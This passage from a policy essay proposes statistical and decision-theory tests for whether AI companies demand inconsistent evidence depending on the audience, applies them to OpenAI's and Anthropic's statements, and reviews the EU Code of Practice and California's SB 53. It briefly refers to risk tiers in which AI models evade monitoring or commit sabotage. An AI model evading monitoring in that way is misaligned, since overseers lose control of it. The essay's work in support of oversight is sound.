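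A statement that hurts the speaker deserves more weight. When Anthropic told investors that it had failed to notice one acceleration until afterwards, it had little commercial reason to invent the failure. This rule still needs care, because securities law gave Anthropic a reason to disclose bad news, and some investors might have liked hearing that progress was faster than expected.

Outsiders can therefore use incentives to decide which statements to check first and how much to rely on a company's word. They can't tell from incentives whether the speaker believed the statement, or would have asked for the same evidence if the conclusion had been unwelcome. Incentives also don't matter much once others have the evidence. METR, for example, could work out Anthropic's acceleration from the company's own figures, however the company described it.

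## Tests for inconsistent standards

METR could check Anthropic's account of its own acceleration because it had the company's figures. Outsiders who suspect a double standard usually have less evidence, perhaps a speech, a contract and a few lines of testimony. Six tests, adapted from decision theory, psychology and economics, could help them check whether a company or its critics demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike. The tests are proposals, and anyone who fails one should have a chance to explain the result before others treat it as proof of a double standard.

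| Test | What an investigator compares | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Two statements about one forecast | Anyone who has both statements |
| Implied cost ratio | An investment and a position on a policy | Anyone who can estimate the investment's returns |
| Ordering | Positions on two policies | Anyone who can rank the costs of error |
| Reversed conclusion | Two groups of analysts who see the same chart | The company, or researchers with access to its staff |
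| Forecast errors | Forecasts for two audiences, and the results | Anyone with a long enough record |
| Registered thresholds | A rule and the decisions that followed | Anyone, if the company published the rule beforehand |

### Matching statements

The investigator takes two statements that seem to conflict and writes down five things about each. For the hypothetical company, the notes might look like this.

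| | Paper for the board | Testimony to the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI does most AI research | AI does most AI research |
| Deadline | Two years | Two years |
| Probability | 30% | Not stated |
| Speaker | Head of forecasting | Head of policy |
| Evidence available | Trend through 13 models | Trend through 13 models |

The only missing figure is the witness's probability, which a lawmaker could ask for. If the witness also says 30 percent, the company is using two standards of evidence, and the investigator can then examine the consequences of error. If the witness says 5 percent, the company has given two probabilities for the same event, and those consequences are irrelevant.

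Forecasts with different deadlines can still conflict. Anything that happens by the end of 2027 has also happened by the end of 2028, so the later deadline can't have the lower probability. If a company tells investors that a capability has a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, it can't consistently tell lawmakers that the chance is 25 percent by the end of 2028, unless it learned something between the two statements. Any figure of 40 percent or higher would be consistent.

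An investigator who compares enough statements will find apparent conflicts at any company. Twenty statements to investors and 20 to lawmakers make 400 possible pairs. If loose wording makes 1 percent of consistent pairs look inconsistent, the investigator will find about four apparent conflicts at a company that has done nothing wrong. One safeguard is to decide in advance which speeches and documents to include. Another is to have two people classify the statements without knowing the audience. Campaign groups should be tested the same way, since they also speak to different audiences, including donors, journalists and legislators.

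Asking for more evidence in one case than in another does not prove a double standard, even when the forecasts match exactly, because the consequences of error may justify the difference. A developer's statements may also differ for innocent reasons, such as new results arriving between them or an employee giving a personal opinion that the company doesn't share.

### Working backwards from an investment

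A company's spending can put a lower limit on the probability it gives to a forecast. Suppose the company pays 1 unit for equipment that will be worth 5 if the forecast comes true and nothing if it doesn't. At a probability of $p$, the equipment is worth $5p$ on average, so the purchase makes sense only if $p$ is at least 20 percent.

The company then tells a legislature that the same forecast is too weak to justify a reporting rule. By the threshold formula, this is reasonable only if $F/(F+M)$ is at least $p$, which means

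$$\frac{F}{M} \ge \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 20 percent, the right-hand side is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, so the company must believe that a false alarm would do at least a quarter as much harm as a miss. In the invented figures for the reporting rule, a false alarm did 1 unit of harm and a miss did 20. To defend its position, the company would have to show that a false alarm would do at least 5 units of harm, or that a miss would do no more than 4.

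This result depends heavily on the assumption that the equipment would be worthless if the forecast failed. If the company could then sell it for $r$, the purchase makes sense when $5p + (1-p)r$ is at least 1, so the lowest probability that justifies it is $(1-r)/(5-r)$.

| Value of the equipment if the forecast fails | Lowest probability that justifies buying | Lowest cost ratio that justifies rejecting the rule |
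|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 9.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 0.025 |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0 |

If the company could recover 90 percent of its money, it might have bought the equipment on a probability of 3 percent. The threshold for the reporting rule was 4.8 percent, so the company could reject the rule without being inconsistent. An investigator who doesn't know the resale value can't tell this company from one with a double standard.

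Borrowing also weakens the inference. If lenders put up half the money and lose it when the forecast fails, the owners risk 0.5 units for a return of 4.5 (ignoring interest), so buying makes sense for them at a probability of about 11 percent. The company might also want the equipment for other purposes. Or it might reject the rule because waiting a year would do little harm, and then the ratio is between the harm from a false alarm and the harm from the delay.

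The calculation also works for people who support a policy. A campaigner who gives the forecast a 30 percent chance and wants a pause must believe that a miss would be at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The test may be most useful for giving both sides a specific number to defend. The evidence for a double standard is strong when a company rejects the ratio its own decisions imply and can't point to one of these other explanations.

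### Ranking policies without measuring them

Often nobody can put a number on the costs, but people can still rank them. The action threshold can be written as

$$\frac{F}{F+M} = \frac{1}{1+M/F}$$

The confidence needed to justify an action falls whenever a false alarm would do less harm or a miss would do more. If both are true of one action compared with another, the first must therefore never require more confidence than the second.

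A company might support 50 separate state rules that require reports on released models, but say the evidence is too weak for a single national form that also covers models in internal use. If the company agrees that the single form would be less work and reveal more, it is demanding stronger evidence for the rule that should need less. The investigator doesn't need to know what probability the company gives to any forecast, as long as the company uses the same probability for both rules.

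Most pairs of policies are harder to rank, because the cheaper one usually also prevents less harm. A slightly stronger version of the test can handle some of these. Policy A needs less confidence than policy B whenever

$$\frac{F_A}{F_B} < \frac{M_A}{M_B}$$

In the invented figures, a needless reporting rule imposes a tenth of the burden of needless testing (1 unit against 10), while failing to adopt a needed reporting rule does two-thirds as much harm as failing to require needed testing (20 against 30). Reporting should therefore require less confidence than testing. People can make this comparison by weighing paperwork against paperwork and harm against harm, without deciding how many hours of paperwork equal a life.

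A company can have good reasons for breaking the expected order. If a testing law already reveals how much research AI does, a reporting rule adds little, so the harm of not having one has to be estimated with the testing law in place. The company may also think a policy violates someone's rights, and better evidence for the forecast wouldn't remove that objection. Or it may support one bill over another only because that bill has a chance of passing. The test applies when the company's stated objection is that the evidence is too weak.

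### Results from the public record

OpenAI passes the matching test, as far as anyone can apply it, because its announcement of a research intern and its rating of Astra below High described different capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian law, sets three tiers for loss of control. The lowest tier includes a model that "reliably completes well-defined coding tasks". The middle tier requires work broadly equivalent to a human expert's on complex, sustained tasks, and an ability to evade monitoring. OpenAI defined its intern by "well-defined research tasks", which is closer to the wording of the lowest tier.

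OpenAI writes in the same document that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. It did so for GPT-5 in biology, which meant adding safeguards. A needless High rating for Astra in self-improvement would have done almost no harm, because the necessary protections were already in place. By the ordering test, that rating should therefore have needed less confidence than the one in biology, unless wrongly withholding it would also have done almost no harm, which is possible. To settle this, OpenAI would have to say how confident it was that Astra fell short of High after considering its company-wide data.

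The implied cost ratio can't be calculated for OpenAI's plan to build an automated researcher by March 2028, because the company hasn't published a probability of meeting that target and its computing capacity has other uses.

Anthropic's two statements in November about its threshold for automated research also described different events. Its spending implies no minimum probability of automated research, because customers can use the same machines. Jack Clark published a probability of more than 60 percent that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Anyone who holds that view and rejects a precaution against it must think that a false alarm would do at least 1.5 times as much harm as a miss. Anthropic's refusal to pause unilaterally easily meets this condition if, as the company argues, such a pause would prevent very little harm. But Clark's figure is not the company's,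 and the prospectus gives no equivalent.

The ordering test is also inconclusive for Anthropic's June decision to make Claude less helpful to people building frontier models, months before the company declared its own threshold crossed. The restriction burdened customers and the declaration created work for Anthropic, but outsiders can't compare these burdens because nobody has published an estimate of the harm to customers.

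Anthropic's policy proposals are a closer match, because the June proposal and the October draft bill concern the same power to block dangerous models. In June, Anthropic proposed that developers test for certain risks, chosen partly because they were "plausibly enabled by frontier AI systems in the near term". This is a much lower standard than "clearly here", the phrase Amodei used the same month. Under the June proposal, the government could block models that posed a "significant" risk, whereas the October draft bill required the risk to be "imminent".

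Amodei thought the danger had grown between June and October, so justifying the power to block should have required less confidence in October, unless false alarms had also become more harmful. Anthropic could argue that they had, since the government's ad hoc block of Claude Fable 5 may have raised the company's estimate of how often officials would misuse the power. However, the summary Anthropic published alongside Amodei's June essay had already asked for "concrete safeguards" against misuse.

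That summary offers a better defence, that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch approach" and adapt it as models improved. A narrow bill might be a reasonable first step, but the October draft left any such adaptation to a future act of Congress. This case comes closest of all to a double standard, but there is no statement of how likely Anthropic thought a catastrophe was in either month, or how often it expected wrongful blocks.

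### Reversing the conclusion

A lawmaker can also ask the witness, "Would you accept this evidence if it supported a subsidy for your company?" The psychologist Philip Tetlock recommended such questions, which he called turnabout tests, for politically sensitive research. Someone judging a study imagines that the same methods had produced the opposite finding and asks whether the study would seem just as good or bad.

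Asking people whether they apply consistent standards is easy, but they can simply say yes, so an experiment is more reliable. *The psychology of psychology* (2015) suggests one to test whether research boards, funding agencies and journal reviewers reject politically unwelcome work while giving scientific reasons. Researchers would describe the same work in terms that appeal to the opposite values and see whether the decisions changed.

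An AI developer could adapt this idea for its own analysts. It would show them all the same chart of capability scores and the same forecast that AI will do most AI research within two years. It would then randomly assign each analyst one of two policies that the forecast might support, either a subsidy for the company's data centres or a rule that burdens the company. Both groups would read that their policy would cost the public \$10 million if the forecast failed and bring a net benefit of \$30 million if it came true. Each analyst would then judge separately how likely the forecast is to come true and whether the evidence is strong enough to adopt the policy.

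Since the costs are equal, the threshold is 25 percent in both groups, and the answers should be about the same.

| Average probability | Share who call the evidence sufficient | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both groups | Same in both groups | No detectable effect of preference |
| Same in both groups | Higher for the subsidy | Different standards of evidence |
| Higher for the subsidy | Higher for the subsidy | The policy affected the forecast, and perhaps the standard too |

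The pattern in the second row would be the clearest sign of a double standard. In the third, the researchers could compare analysts who gave similar probabilities, but random assignment would no longer fully protect that comparison from confounding.

Tappin and colleagues found that in studies of political bias, changing a result also changes how plausible it is. The experiment largely avoids this problem because the forecast that AI will do most research is equally likely to be true whether it supports a subsidy or a rule. An analyst might suspect that legislators proposed the rule because they had secret information, so the instructions should say that both policies are invented.

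Small companies would struggle to find enough analysts. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other would call the evidence sufficient, researchers need about 97 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A difference of 55 against 45 percent would take about 392 per group. With only 20 per group, they could reliably detect nothing smaller than about 72 against 28 percent, so finding no difference would be very weak evidence that none exists. Several companies could pool their results, or each analyst could judge multiple charts over several months. The second option needs fewer analysts, but they might work out the purpose of the experiment.

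The analysts might also ignore the stated harm from each mistake. Someone who believes that laws are harder to repeal than subsidies could reasonably demand more evidence for the rule, regardless of the instructions. Researchers could check this by asking the analysts at the end how much harm they think each mistake would do. Even a clear result would describe the analysts as a group and wouldn't show that the witness, or any other individual, had a double standard.

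In its real work, a company worried about the result could have forecasters write down their probability before learning which decision it was for, so that nobody's view of a policy could affect the forecast. Executives could still change the standard afterwards, but the change would be easier to see.

People may also demand too much evidence for a change simply because they are used to how things are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, looked for this bias in debates about enhancing human intelligence. Someone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad should consider whether lowering it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they have to explain why the present level happens to be about right. This needs explaining because, according to a passage quoted in *Reversal test*, when a quantity can take a wide range of values, few of them can be better than the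 values just above and below.

Lawmakers could test for inconsistent standards by asking a witness who opposes any increase in what companies must report whether they would also oppose a reduction and, if so, why the current amount is best. They could test the standard of evidence in the same way. If a witness wants the legislature to be 60 percent confident of a danger before adopting a rule, lawmakers could ask how confident of safety it should be before repealing one.

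Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify keeping the status quo. A company may have built its systems around the current reports, making any change expensive, and the present rules may have been carefully negotiated. The reversal test can expose an unexplained attachment to the status quo, but it can't show whether that attachment comes from commercial interest, because an official with nothing to gain might share it.

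### Inferring preferences from forecast errors

A forecaster may keep making the same kind of mistake because the opposite mistake would be worse. A shop that loses customers whenever it runs out of bread will tend to bake too much. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005) presents a way to estimate, from a series of forecasts, how much worse one kind of error would have to be than the other for the forecasts to be reasonable. The method doesn't require knowing how the forecaster produced them.

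In the simplest version, the cost of an error is proportional to its size, but errors in one direction can cost more than errors in the other. If $y$ is the result and $f$ is the forecast, the cost is

$$L = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y-f) & \text{if the forecast was too low} \\ (1-\alpha)\,(f-y) & \text{if the forecast was too high} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.5 both errors are equally bad. At 0.8 an underestimate is four times as bad as an overestimate of the same size.

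The forecaster minimises the expected cost by choosing a number that has a probability of $\alpha$ of being too high. An investigator can therefore estimate $\alpha$ simply by counting how often the forecasts were too high. Suppose a company gives its board 40 capability forecasts, of which 28 turn out too high. The estimate is 28/40, or 0.7, so the company seems to treat underestimates as 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, times as bad as overestimates. The standard error is

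$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{40}} \approx 0.07$$

which gives a 95 percent interval for $\alpha$ of about 0.56 to 0.84. The true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.3, but the two errors probably don't matter equally to the company.

Someone who considers underestimates 2.3 times as bad as overestimates should prepare for any capability level with more than a 30 percent chance of being reached, because 1/(1 + 2.3) is about 0.3. The investigator can compare that threshold for action with the confidence the company demands from lawmakers.

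The next step is to repeat the calculation for forecasts the company gave to legislators. If only 12 of 40 such forecasts were too high, $\alpha$ would be 0.3, and the company would seem to consider overestimates worse than underestimates. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the 80 forecasts were independent. The method is most useful when the two audiences received forecasts of different things, because anyone could see a conflict between two forecasts of the same thing without waiting for the results.

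A company that gives lawmakers lower capability forecasts than it gives its board isn't necessarily applying a double standard, since people who fear different errors can reasonably plan around different parts of the same range. It would be applying one if it presented both sets of forecasts as its best estimates and couldn't explain why lawmakers had more to fear from overestimates than the board did. It could avoid suspicion by saying which part of its range each forecast came from.

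The conclusion can also change with the assumed penalty for large errors. Suppose eight of ten forecasts are too low by 1 point and two are too high by 10 points. Counting errors gives an $\alpha$ of 0.2, so the forecaster seems to fear overestimates. If the penalty rises with the square of the error, $\alpha$ is the share of the total error that comes from overestimates, which is 20 points out of 28, or 0.71. The same forecaster now seems to fear underestimates. An investigator should report both versions and treat the test as inconclusive if they disagree.

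A forecaster may also just be bad at forecasting. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) showed that the standard tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who fears one kind of error more than the other. Its method checks whether the forecaster could have predicted the errors. Suppose a company's forecasts are too high 70 percent of the time. If that rate is the same whether the previous forecast was too high or too low, a greater fear of forecasting too low could explain the pattern. If the rate is 85 percent after a forecast that was too high and 35 percent after one that was too low, the company failed to learn from its mistakes, and no fixed value of $\alpha$ explains that.

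The economists Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied the method to oil price forecasts, checking the errors against the previous forecast error, the previous oil price, or both. Aretz, Bartram and Pope (2011), in *Asymmetric loss functions and the rationality of expected stock returns*, applied it to individual forecasters' expectations for the American stock market. Earlier researchers had often judged those forecasts irrational, but they had assumed that forecasting too high was as bad as forecasting too low.

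AI companies have not yet published enough dated, numerical forecasts for this test. To distinguish an $\alpha$ of 0.7 from one of 0.5 with the usual reliability, an investigator needs about 47 independent forecasts, or about 93 per audience to compare two audiences. A company that published one forecast a quarter would take nearly 12 years to reach 47. Publishing forecasts on a dozen subjects would be faster, but they might not be independent, because a single surprise can make them all wrong. For example, counting each of Todd's low forecasts as separate evidence could wrongly suggest a strong fear of overestimating.

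### Registering thresholds in advance

All five tests would be easier to run if companies committed to decision rules before they knew the results. For each important decision, a company would write down the event, the measurement, the level that triggers action, the confidence it requires, the action and who decides. If publishing this record would help competitors or attackers, the company could give a sealed copy to an auditor instead. When the evidence arrived, outsiders or the auditor would compare the decision with the record.

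A pattern of missed deadlines or revised thresholds might show that a company applies inconsistent standards, though a single instance would prove little. Suppose a company changes eight thresholds after seeing its models' scores, and a panel that doesn't know the scores judges that seven of the changes made the threshold harder to cross. If changes in either direction were equally likely, at least seven of the eight would make the threshold harder to cross only 3.5 percent of the time. There might still be an innocent explanation. If the company had deliberately set its original thresholds too low as a precaution, it would raise most of them as it learned more. It could support that explanation by showing that it had described the thresholds as cautious from the start.

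Outsiders could test Anthropic's consistency using the five dated revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy published between October 2024 and April 2026. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the release of Claude Opus 4 with the 2023 policy and concluded that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. This kind of comparison is harder with the current version, which Mowshowitz calls "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Changing a plan doesn't break a promise, so an investigator would have to rely on the reasons the company gives for the change.

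Other companies' records are often vaguer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), developers have published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lack numerical thresholds or a clear decision-maker.

### What the law already requires

Some of the necessary information now exists because of two sets of rules. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced AI models. Companies can sign the Code to comply with the EU's AI Act, or show compliance in another way. The Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is a binding state law.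 Its main duties apply to developers that have more than \$500 million in yearly revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached | A public description of how the company defines and assesses thresholds |
| Forecast of reaching the next threshold | Required | Not required |
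| Development plans | A general description covering the next six months | Not required |
| Changes to the framework | A log of what changed and why | Publication within 30 days, with a justification, if the change is material |
| Risks from internal use | Part of the company's risk assessment | A summary to the state, normally every three months |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk, without sensitive details | The framework and a report on each new model, with permitted redactions |

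For every risk with tiers, the Code requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. This requirement covers automated AI research at least in part, because the Code's definition of loss of control includes risks from models that autonomously create or improve AI systems.

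Under the Code, a company that can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable must take measures to keep them acceptable before it proceeds. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Signatories also recognise that they should take account of extrapolated research trends when they identify risks. A signatory would therefore find it hard to tell a legislature that trends are the wrong kind of evidence, although it could still argue that a particular trend was weak.

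Each company sends its full framework, including its forecasts, to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing advanced AI, but the public may get only a summary. OpenAI's public summary, its Frontier Governance Framework, describes the tiers for loss of control but gives no dates for reaching them. Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code, so it too would have to give the AI Office such forecasts. METR (2025) published a sample framework for companies with a separate section for timelines to higher tiers.

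With the full documents, the AI Office could run the matching test on evidence that no one else outside the companies has. It could compare OpenAI's estimate for a higher loss-of-control tier with the company's target of an automated researcher by March 2028, and ask about any large gap. A gap could be reasonable, since a target isn't a forecast and OpenAI's higher tiers also involve an ability to evade monitoring. The Code also recognises that companies may change their views about future developments.

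It is less certain that the AI Office has the staff for this. When the final Code appeared in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job" at the Office, and recommended a foresight unit. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission has since discussed forecasting methods with the signatories and is considering combined industry-wide forecasts. A combined forecast could be published without exposing any one company's plans, but it would hide the differences between a company's statements that these tests are meant to find.

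SB 53 gives the public more information in some respects. Anthropic responded with a Frontier Compliance Framework that sets out tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control by AI. But the summaries of risks from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's public-records law doesn't cover them. These summaries are probably the most relevant documents on automated research, which happens inside companies before customers see its results.

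The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This might apply to a company that privately considered such a risk serious but told lawmakers it was negligible. It wouldn't apply to every inconsistent capability forecast, because a claim about how much research AI will do is not necessarily a claim about catastrophe. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption might cover a witness who had never seen the internal forecast, though a court could question whether it was reasonable to testify without asking for it.

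Enforcement is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. If so, the state might learn of a contradiction between a company's private and public forecasts only if an employee reported it.

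California could make these contradictions easier to find by adding the European duty to forecast to SB 53 and requiring companies to publish a date range for each threshold. Legislators could then read a company's forecast before its witness testifies. Companies that follow the EU Code already prepare such estimates, so this would add little work. Publication could do some harm by showing competitors how fast a developer expects to advance, but a broad range would reduce that harm.
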